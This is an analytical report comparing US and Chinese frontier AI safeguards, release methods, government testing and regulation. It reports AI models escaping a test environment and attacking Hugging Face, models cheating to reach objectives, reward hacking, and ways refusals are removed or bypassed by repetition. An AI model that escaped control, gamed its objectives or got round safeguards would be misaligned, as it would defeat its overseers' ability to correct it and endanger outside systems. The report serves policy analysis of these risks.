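# Does a frontier AI model's national origin change its safety risk? US and Chinese safeguards compared

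## What counts as a safeguard, and what national origin means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, and people in almost any country can use them. Governments, businesses and researchers disagree about whether a model's country of origin should affect the decision to use it. Some think a model built under American company and government oversight is safer to deploy than one built in China. Others think safety depends mainly on how the developer releases a model and who runs it afterwards, and that nationality is a poor guide to either. Much of the recent testing and policy concerns offensive cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit flaws in software, because the same skill can be used to repair systems or break into them.

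Three American and four Chinese developers recur throughout the evidence. OpenAI makes the GPT models, which run its ChatGPT service, Anthropic makes the Claude models, whose recent versions are named Opus, Fable and Mythos, and Google makes the Gemini models. Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek became widely known abroad with its R1 model in January 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Z.ai makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

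The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has also published an analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capability. Both measure individual hacking skills, and UK AISI also has models attempt full attacks on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. They jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in 2026. Because CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the dispute, its findings are more credible when UK AISI shares them.

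### Protections inside the model and around it

A model-level safeguard is a protection trained into a model's weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a prompt. The usual example is a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which a developer produces by training the model further on examples of requests it should decline. This tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, so every copy of the model includes it, and anyone who can edit the weights can weaken it.

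A system-level safeguard is a protection that the host places around the model. It may be a classifier (a separate program that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous), a check on who holds an account, or monitoring of use over time. Moonshot AI's *错误说明*, a list of error messages for programmers, includes one for requests that a content filter rejects as "high risk". The filter is part of Moonshot's service, so someone who downloads a Kimi model and runs it elsewhere does not get it.

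Safeguards can fail in more than one way. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Testers often report a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, with and without a jailbreak. That rate is evidence about misuse by the user, but much weaker evidence about agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email, document or web page take over an AI agent that reads them. The user is the victim of a hijacking, and a model that reliably refuses criminal requests may still follow hidden instructions.

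Some risk also lies outside both layers as people usually describe them. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) reports that Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist, thinks much of the danger comes from the harness, the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to open files or run code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, the main online library of downloadable models, also points to the permissions an agent receives and whether it works in an isolated environment. The organisation that deploys the agent makes these choices, and can make them well or badly with a model from either country.

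### Open and closed release

A closed model can be used only through services that its developer controls or licenses. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Many writers call such models "open source", though People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that for AI the phrase mainly means open weights, and developers usually keep the training data and training code private. Outsiders can therefore alter an open-weight model but usually can't see how it was made.

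The release method determines who can change a model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can respond to a new jailbreak by adjusting its classifier or replacing the model, and every user then gets the new version. With an open-weight model, whoever holds a copy decides whether to make such changes, and can also remove the refusals. CAISI mentions abliteration, a method for removing refusal behaviour from the weights, and treats its prompt-based results for open models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

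A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, because a downloaded copy runs without any connection to the company that made it. The developer can delete its own download page or publish a safer successor, but existing copies keep working, and their holders may pass them on. A licence does not solve this either. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a software licence that lets recipients use, modify and redistribute it.

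This makes the days before publication unusually important. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities, and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company gave selected security partners access in the meantime and acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

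### Four things "a Chinese model" can mean

Strictly, a model's national origin is the country whose laws and government have authority over its developer, and it stays the same wherever the model is used. In ordinary speech, "a Chinese model" may refer to any of four facts, each relevant to a different risk.

- Whose law governs the developer. This affects what the developer had to train into the model, and what it may publish next. For a Chinese company the relevant authorities include the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which administers China's technology export controls.
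- Where the weights run. The location of the machines affects whether prompts leave the user's country and which authorities can demand the data on them.
- Who operates the service. The operator chooses the system-level safeguards, holds any logs and can close an account.
- Where the user is. The user's location determines which laws bind the user and which services will accept them.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, complicates even the strict sense of national origin. If a company in Beijing trains a model partly on an American model's answers, Chinese law still governs the company, but some of its model's behaviour comes from the American one.

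### GLM-5.2 by three routes

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A user in Chicago can reach it in at least three ways, and Z.ai is its developer in all of them.

The most direct way is Z.ai's own service. The developer is Chinese, but even here users contract with a Singapore company, Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd., which operates the service. Under Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026), Singapore law governs the contract and disputes go to arbitration there. Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) states that the company generally processes personal data in Singapore, though it may share data with affiliates in the Z.ai group, and with government bodies where it believes the law requires it. These documents do not settle whether Chinese authorities could access the data through the parent company.

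This route has both layers of protection. The model has its trained refusals, and Z.ai describes "AI-driven filtering mechanisms" around it, though it concedes that some inappropriate material may get through. Its API returns an error when it detects unsafe or sensitive content in a prompt or an answer. The terms forbid threats to critical infrastructure, the spread of malicious programs and attempts to bypass security measures, and Z.ai reserves the right to suspend any account it judges to be in breach. Z.ai also excludes people in Iran, North Korea and Cuba, among other places, and tells users in the United States not to process regulated health records or export-controlled technical data.

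Z.ai can change all of this, including the model itself, at any time. Businesses that build products on the service must manage their own users' behaviour and set up their own monitoring. Z.ai also states that it does not store these customers' prompts and answers, which is good for confidentiality but probably leaves it less to examine if someone later reports misuse. Contract terms show which powers a company has kept, but they are poor evidence of how often it uses them.

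The second way is through an American cloud. Microsoft lists the model as *FW-GLM-5.2* in Foundry, its catalogue of AI models for businesses, but another company, Fireworks AI, runs it. Microsoft classes it as a non-Microsoft product and warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems and that its usual documentation on where data stays does not apply. Other American companies also host the model. NVIDIA offers it in a trial service under NVIDIA's own terms, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it, and Cloudflare offers it to programmers on its platform.

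On this route, GLM-5.2 keeps its trained refusals if the host has left the weights alone, but Z.ai's filters and account rules apply only in Z.ai's own service. The host adds its own system-level safeguards, though it may add few, and Microsoft's catalogue entry does not specify which content filters apply to this model. The host can change those safeguards at any time, and the MIT licence lets it change the weights too. Z.ai cannot change either on the host's service, and if it publishes a version with better refusals, each host decides whether to adopt it. A buyer who knows that the model is hosted in America therefore knows who is responsible for the protections, but still has to ask what they are.

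The third way is to download the weights and run them on one's own servers. Prompts then need not leave those servers, which removes most of the worry about a foreign operator reading them. The download includes only the model-level protection. As eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out, the organisation running the model has to provide access controls, logging and monitoring, and enforce its own policies. A careful organisation may do this better than a commercial host would, but an attacker will not do it at all and can also remove the model's refusals. Self-hosting is therefore the strongest of the three routes against data exposure and the weakest against deliberate misuse.

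The distinction affects how to read the government tests. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers without adding system-level safeguards, to match what a self-hosting user would have. It tested the American models through their developers' services, with classifiers on where the public version has them. Both setups are realistic, but the finding that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often than American models do comes from comparing a model on its own with complete services. CAISI cautions that tests through Z.ai's own interface might give different results.

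### Origin and release method

All four combinations of origin and release method exist, although the examples are far from evenly matched.

| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| US developer | Amazon's Ergo | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Chinese developer | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro; Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (2025); GLM-5.3 from 14 to 25 August 2026, before its weights came out |

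Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as an open-weight model for software work on 1 December 2026. Chinese closed models are the smallest group. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own services, but GLM-5.3 was closed for only eleven days.

Most public comparisons set a US closed model against a Chinese open one, so they cannot isolate the effect of origin. Suppose a model's compliance rate is a baseline *a* for a US closed model, plus *b* if the developer is Chinese, plus *c* if the weights are open. The US closed model then scores *a* and the Chinese open model scores *a + b + c*, a gap of *b + c*. If that gap is 30 percentage points, origin might account for all of it or none of it, and testing more models of the same two kinds will not separate *b* from *c*. Estimating *b* requires a US model and a Chinese model released the same way, such as Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, tested with the same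 protections around them.

Even then, differences in capability could confound the comparison, since a weaker model may refuse less or be less able to help. On Amazon's own working tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 85.3. These are the vendor's own figures, but they suggest that the two open models are closer in capability to each other than either is to Claude Opus 5.5, a closed American frontier model.

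Even with better matching, release method may itself be partly a result of origin. The Wire China observes that open weights have suited both China's AI industry and the government in Beijing. A Chinese developer may therefore publish weights partly because it is Chinese, so someone forecasting what China's AI industry will release could reasonably care about *b + c*. For a company choosing between two downloadable models, or a government considering a ban on models by country, the relevant number is *b*, because a ban on Chinese models would leave an American open-weight model just as easy to modify.

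### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

The question became prominent over about eighteen months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning performance came close to that of OpenAI's best public model, and American officials and investors began to treat Chinese models as serious competitors. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. By March 2026 Chinese models were an ordinary commercial product in the United States, and AWS's *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced two of them for Amazon's cloud customers. In April two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had recorded, which made it more consequential if an open model caught up. GLM-5.2 followed in June, and security researchers worried that advanced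 hacking ability was becoming cheap and widely accessible, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described how the release came while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 16 July Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which within a day took first place from Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. The next day Xi Jinping, speaking in Shanghai, urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and also warned about the pace of AI's advance. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, which let developers anywhere download, run and adapt the model, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported.

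## The arguments for and against treating origin as a risk

Remler (2026) makes the fullest case for treating origin as a risk in *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, a few weeks before Kimi K3. Daniel Remler worked on AI policy at the US State Department before joining the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that the most significant dangers of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds and uses it. He accepts that any capable model without adequate safeguards carries some risk, whoever made it, but argues that Communist Party rule adds to that risk.

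### The case in *Red Lines*

The argument for treating origin as a risk starts with Chinese law, which obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. A policy called military-civil fusion also aims to make commercial technology available to the army. Remler thinks no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse a request from the Communist Party. He adds that the party has uses for AI in almost all of its priorities, including military planning, censorship and industrial growth.

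Remler describes two ways this reaches the United States. The party can use AI directly, which he calls state instrumentalisation, for example in hacking or covert influence campaigns. Chinese models can also spread abroad without any order from Beijing, because they are cheap and downloadable, until foreign users depend on them. A ministry that has built its systems around a Chinese model will find it slow and costly to switch, and the model may bring the party's account of Taiwan or Tiananmen into foreign software.

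Remler accepts that self-hosting keeps data out of China and prevents anyone there from tampering with the answers, but argues that it does not remove the political slant or the vulnerability to hidden instructions, because both are in the weights. He also doubts that users can confine Chinese models to unimportant work, since a start-up's code may end up with a defence contractor.

The Chinese state's direct use of AI is a good reason to care about China's access to advanced chips. It is a much weaker reason for an American hospital to avoid GLM-5.2, because the Chinese army's use of a model does not make the hospital's copy more dangerous. American models also have military uses. Remler himself cites reports that Claude helped American forces select targets in Iran, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta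 all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. Remler's argument depends on American companies being able to refuse such uses, and Anthropic has kept some limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The spread of Chinese models is more relevant to choosing a model, but only some of the risks are specific to Chinese models. Remler worries that weak refusals and open weights help criminals and hostile states, though he concedes that American open-weight models can also be modified. The political content and the Chinese government's early knowledge of flaws do depend on origin. Chinese companies must report software vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly, so the security services could learn of a weakness in a model before its foreign users do. This is plausible, but Remler supports it by analogy with Huawei's network equipment and cites no case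 involving an AI model.

His own evidence suggests that the weak refusals and the political slant have different causes. In reasoning models from several Chinese companies, refusals of harmful biology questions collapsed, then recovered after public benchmarks exposed the problem. He reports that the slant has grown with each generation. The weak refusals look like neglect, which companies correct when outsiders are watching, while the slant looks like obedience.

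Remler's later essay in Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, proposes common tests for jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and political alignment. Any model that passed, American or foreign, "would be considered safe", though he thinks no Chinese model would come close to passing today. Under this proposal, origin is a basis for predicting test results, and a Chinese developer could prove the prediction wrong. Yet Remler also cites the 2024 American ban on Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, as a possible precedent. The Commerce Department based that ban on Russia's legal power over the company, regardless of how well the software worked.

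These two standards conflict, and the conflict matters more for some uses than for others. An antivirus company has privileged access to its customers' machines and can change its product overnight, so a good test result offers little assurance about later versions. The same is true of a model hosted by a Chinese company. But the developer can't change downloaded weights after they have been tested. Jurisdiction is therefore a stronger reason to avoid a Chinese service than to avoid Chinese weights, unless the developer has hidden something in the weights that the tests miss.

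### Two replies

Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models are not inherently safer, and that the quality of governance may now matter more than who builds the most powerful model. Wei Wei, who wrote the article for the South China Morning Post, is a former correspondent for the state broadcaster China Central Television. The argument is based on a July 2026 breach in which OpenAI models escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Several closed models reportedly gave Hugging Face little help because their rules could not distinguish attacker from victim, so its engineers analysed the attack with their own copy of GLM-5.2.

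One counterexample can disprove the claim that closed models are "inherently" safer, but it can't show that they are no safer on average. GLM-5.2 was useful to the defenders because it did not refuse to work with malicious code, which would also make it useful to an attacker. Wei's example is also more about how a model is released than where it comes from, since a comparably capable American open-weight model with equally loose refusals could have done the same work. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* found that some Chinese commentators focused on how Chinese organisations should protect themselves, rather than treating the breach as proof that American AI is dangerous.

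American companies have defended open weights too. Microsoft led an open letter in July 2026 that 235 companies signed, including NVIDIA, Amazon and eventually OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon all earn money when customers run such models on their chips or cloud servers, so their agreement with Wei is weaker evidence than it appears.

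Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues more broadly from the same breach that a model's origin is of little help in deciding how to govern it, and that governments should focus on testing what models do. The OpenAI model ran on American chips, in an American data centre, for an American company, so a ban on Chinese models would not have prevented the breach. The voluntary American review of new models would not have helped either, because the escape happened inside a private research environment before any review was due. The paper also cites a recent UK AISI study in which every model cheated at times to reach its objective.

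This is a strong argument against the view that American origin is enough to make a model safe. It does not show that the risks are equal, because two models that both cheat "at times" may do so at very different rates. Chatham House and Remler also mostly discuss different dangers. The breach was a loss of control, a risk that Remler says may not be unique to Chinese systems and largely leaves to other research. He focuses on what a government might do with a model or to its users, and a failure in an American laboratory is not evidence about that.

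Origin could still affect loss-of-control risk by affecting whether incidents are disclosed. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) finds that laboratories in both countries struggle with reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well on a task. He has found no evidence that a Chinese model broke out of a properly configured test environment or harmed an outside company during training or testing, but he doubts the public would hear about it if one had. Neither country requires public disclosure, but Hugging Face was free to announce the July attack before OpenAI did. Colville considers this kind of disclosure by an outside company less reliable in China. Z.ai took down its public list of vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3 and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

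Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, also expects secrecy. On the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says that a major incident could change Beijing's approach to open release, and that its conduct during COVID-19 suggests it would clamp down before sharing what happened. If she and Colville are right, a lack of publicly reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety for a Chinese lab than for an American one.

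### Release method as the deciding factor

Others think both sides put too much weight on nationality. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A model somewhat less capable than the best can be more dangerous if nothing restrains its use. Papadatos concludes that the industry should not openly release dangerous capabilities. He rejects the argument that open release helps defenders equally, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

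This reasoning would count equally against an American company that published a dangerous model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) turns a similar idea into a rule that developers should release a model openly only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because it would constrain only the developers that accepted it, and an attacker could use a model from any capable developer that did not.

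Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a version of that objection. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. He also dislikes leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Stoica and Papadatos agree about what happens after publication, but Papadatos concludes that developers should not publish, while Stoica concludes that restraint by one country achieves little. Both can be right if restraint works only when both countries practice it.

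Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, argues in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that people who want to misuse AI will move to the most vulnerable model, so everyone's protection against this kind of harm is only as good as that model's safeguards. The average safety of a country's models then matters very little. A ban on Chinese models in American offices would leave them available to attackers, who have no reason to obey it.

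Stoica's argument assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models, which was less certain by November 2026. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs. Restraint in one country is less futile if developers in the other are also holding back, even for their own reasons.

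A narrower version of this view concerns data. According to Semafor, Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server, regardless of who made the model. This addresses the concern about data reaching China, but not the concern about misuse, where the worst case is an attacker running the model on their own server.

### How origin could affect risk

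A Chinese model might be riskier than an American one for several reasons, and some of them would disappear if companies in both countries released models the same way.

State compulsion would remain. Beijing can require political content and could demand less visible help, whether a company publishes weights or runs a closed service. But compulsion makes models more dangerous only if the state wants something dangerous. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie recalls that Chinese regulators held up releases for three to six months in 2023 while they wrote rules for generative AI. Most of the companies' compliance work still concerns political and social content, but Sheehan thinks the government could use the same regulatory system against AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country. The recent cuts in cyber ability followed a MOFCOM proposal to ban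 the export of such tools, which suggests that the government may already be doing so.

The American government can intervene forcefully too. Sheehan's host, Jordan Schneider, says the first government action with a real global effect on a model provider was Trump taking Claude Fable offline. Still, regulation does not seem to explain why the best American models refuse more reliably. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asks why China trails the United States in resisting jailbreaks when China has so much AI regulation and the United States has almost none. Chinese rules have probably aimed mainly at other things, while a few American companies chose to make their models harder to jailbreak. If so, the protection comes from company policy, which the companies can change.

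Commercial incentives would partly remain. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Chinese developers are trying various ways to make money from the wide adoption of their open models, with government support but uncertain prospects. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that open weights let Chinese AI spread abroad without an export licence. A company trying to win users from stronger rivals has reason to release models quickly and have them refuse few requests. That pressure comes from its market position, so an American company in the same position would face it too. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed and promised in July 2026 to open Qwen 3.8. That autumn, Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Its release policy changed while its nationality did not, so origin alone does not determine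 how a company releases its models.

Spending on safety varies greatly within each country. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode that Anthropic sponsored, concedes that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones. Its host argues that much of the reported gap would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded. The Future of Life Institute's index gives failing grades to the American company xAI as well as to China's DeepSeek and Europe's Mistral. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. The developer is therefore a better guide for a buyer than the developer's nationality. That exclusion of OpenAI and Anthropic is less useful to someone choosing between Claude and Kimi, because Anthropic makes Claude.

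If both models were released the same way, the effect of this spending would depend on the type of risk. Better refusals and monitoring would protect against misuse if both models were closed, but if both were open, an attacker could remove the refusals from either and most of that advantage would disappear. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions protects against agent hijacking even when the weights are public, because honest users want to keep that protection.

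Liability gets less attention in this dispute. An American customer could probably hold an American developer liable more easily than a Chinese one, which might give the American firm more reason to be careful. That advantage depends on where the customer is, and it shrinks when a third party hosts the model. Just Security notes that Microsoft's documentation makes customers responsible for evaluating models that Microsoft does not sell directly. If American and Chinese models were released equally openly, much of the practical responsibility would fall on whoever deploys them.

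Release method would, by definition, no longer distinguish the two countries, but it is partly connected to Chinese state power. *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese officials and researchers seem comfortable with open weights partly because they expect to be able to withdraw a model within China by pressuring cloud companies and delisting it. Other governments have less control, so they could not reverse the release in their own countries. If this account is right, Beijing underestimates the harm from open release because most of it occurs abroad.

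### An illustration with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement between Papadatos and those who consider only capability. Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful tasks and two models of unspecified national origin. Model A can complete 50 of the tasks but complies with only 10% of requests, while Model B can complete 20 and complies with 90%.

With one try at each harmful task, A completes 50 × 0.10 = 5 and B completes 20 × 0.90 = 18. B is the weaker model, but it completes more than three times as many tasks because it seldom refuses.

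Now suppose the attacker can try each task ten times without being banned, each refusal is independent of the others, and retrying doesn't help with tasks beyond a model's ability. The chance that A refuses all ten times is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so it complies at least once on about 65% of tasks and completes 50 × 0.65, or about 33. B almost never refuses ten times in a row, so it completes all 20 tasks it is capable of, and A overtakes it on the fifth try.

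| Invented situation | A: tasks completed per 100 | B: tasks completed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 5 | 18 |
| Ten tries, refusals independent, no bans | 33 | 20 |
| Ten tries, each model always refuses the same requests | 5 | 18 |
| The host of A stops the attacker after three tries; B runs on the attacker's servers, ten tries | 14 | 20 |
| The attacker has both sets of weights and removes all refusals | 50 | 20 |
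| Ten tries, with success as well as refusal decided anew each time | 40 | 86 |

A model's capability limits how much harm an attacker can do with it, and its refusals determine how quickly a persistent attacker approaches that limit. Monitoring limits the number of attempts, so refusals are worth much more when the host closes attackers' accounts. If two models both have open weights, refusals no longer affect the comparison, and the more capable model is more dangerous whichever country it comes from.

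The figures assume that tries are independent, but they may not be. A model that consistently recognises a forbidden subject will refuse the tenth request as it refused the first, so extra tries gain nothing. Real attackers, however, learn from each refusal, and one successful jailbreak may work on many tasks, so their later tries can go much better than their first. There is some evidence that repetition alone can work. ASPI's newsletter describes a UK AISI finding that asking again was enough to get past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards. The result also depends on treating ability as fixed, as the last line of the table shows. If a model can fail at a task and later succeed, B comes out far ahead because it keeps trying. All of these figures count tasks equally, although the extra tasks A can do are probably harder and may do more harm.

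The same numbers are relevant to a dispute over how much weaker models matter. A week after Kimi K3's launch, a Semafor column argued that it was well behind the best American models at finding vulnerabilities and so posed little danger to national security. Remler argues that governments should assess what a Chinese model can do, however far it trails. Suppose A can also do everything B can. For an attacker who gets one try at each task with each model, access to B adds about 16 completed tasks to A's 5. If the attacker can try A ten times without being banned, B adds only about 7. B adds more when A is well guarded, so better safeguards on closed American models increase the relative importance of weaker open models.

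### What argument alone cannot settle

The law can show that Beijing has the power to make a company alter its model, but only examining the models could reveal whether it has used that power for anything beyond political content. Even then, a model with a hidden behaviour that no test triggers would look the same as a model without one. People will disagree about this partly because they differ in how much they trust the Chinese state and in how bad they think an undetected backdoor would be in the system they have in mind.

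Other parts of the dispute are easier to measure, such as how often a Chinese model complies with harmful requests compared with an American model released the same way, and how much skill and money it takes to remove the refusals from either. Nobody can deduce these from the countries' political systems. Gleave's claim that attackers move to the least protected model is also a prediction that records of actual attacks could contradict. A change in which models are available could contradict it too, if Chinese developers continue to hold back their strongest models while American companies publish more of theirs.

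## What the rules and company policies of each country require

American and Chinese rules address different problems. In the United States, the main legal duties come from three states, which make the largest developers publish a plan for avoiding catastrophes and then follow it. China makes companies file a generative AI service with the government before they offer it to the public, and the tests involved in filing mostly concern the content it produces. Neither country has a general rule that a regulator must judge a model's weights safe before a company publishes them, though China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 could require licences for some weights.

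### State laws in America

The other two states based their laws on California's *SB 53* (2025). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the day it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

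Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. They must summarise their risk assessments at each release and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause names only these large developers.

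SB 53 does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. Each company sets its own thresholds and protections in a framework, which it can change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague one.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a ransomware attack is arguably overseeing it, so the attack may fall outside the definition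 however much damage it does. Much of the worry about Chinese open-weight models concerns this kind of use.

Incident reporting has a similar gap, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is publicly known to have been injured when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, so the breach would probably have to qualify under a separate clause. That clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymised totals once a year from 2027, but a buyer will learn little from them about any particular model.

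New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups the amended New York law with California's as laws that require developers to assess and disclose risks. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires audits by independent third parties. The governor signed it on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must also report incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

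The audits will be the first outside check required by law in any of the three states. SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three laws a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models across the country. It is much easier for an auditor to establish that a company broke its own framework than that the framework was too weak.

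Six American technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no penalty.

### Company policies and the pause pledge

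American companies have also made promises that go beyond these laws, which they can withdraw. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the protections required at each level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training past a certain point unless it could be certain of safety.

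Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge on 24 February. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant so far. One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors raced ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse, including access controls, bug bounties and classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

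Anthropic's commitment to delay is now much narrower. It applies only to models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not promised to do so.

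This makes Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on those of Chinese companies, because the policy does not limit "competitors" to American ones. If DeepSeek or Moonshot were close to such a model and had weak protections, neither commitment to delay would apply. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but the policy also allows a careless competitor in either country to release Anthropic from a promise to its customers.

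Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned AI and one for automated research. None covers offensive cyber capability, so Anthropic seems to have relied on its own judgement, not a threshold in the policy, when it kept Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does cover cyber capability, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. Under the version published in April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections.

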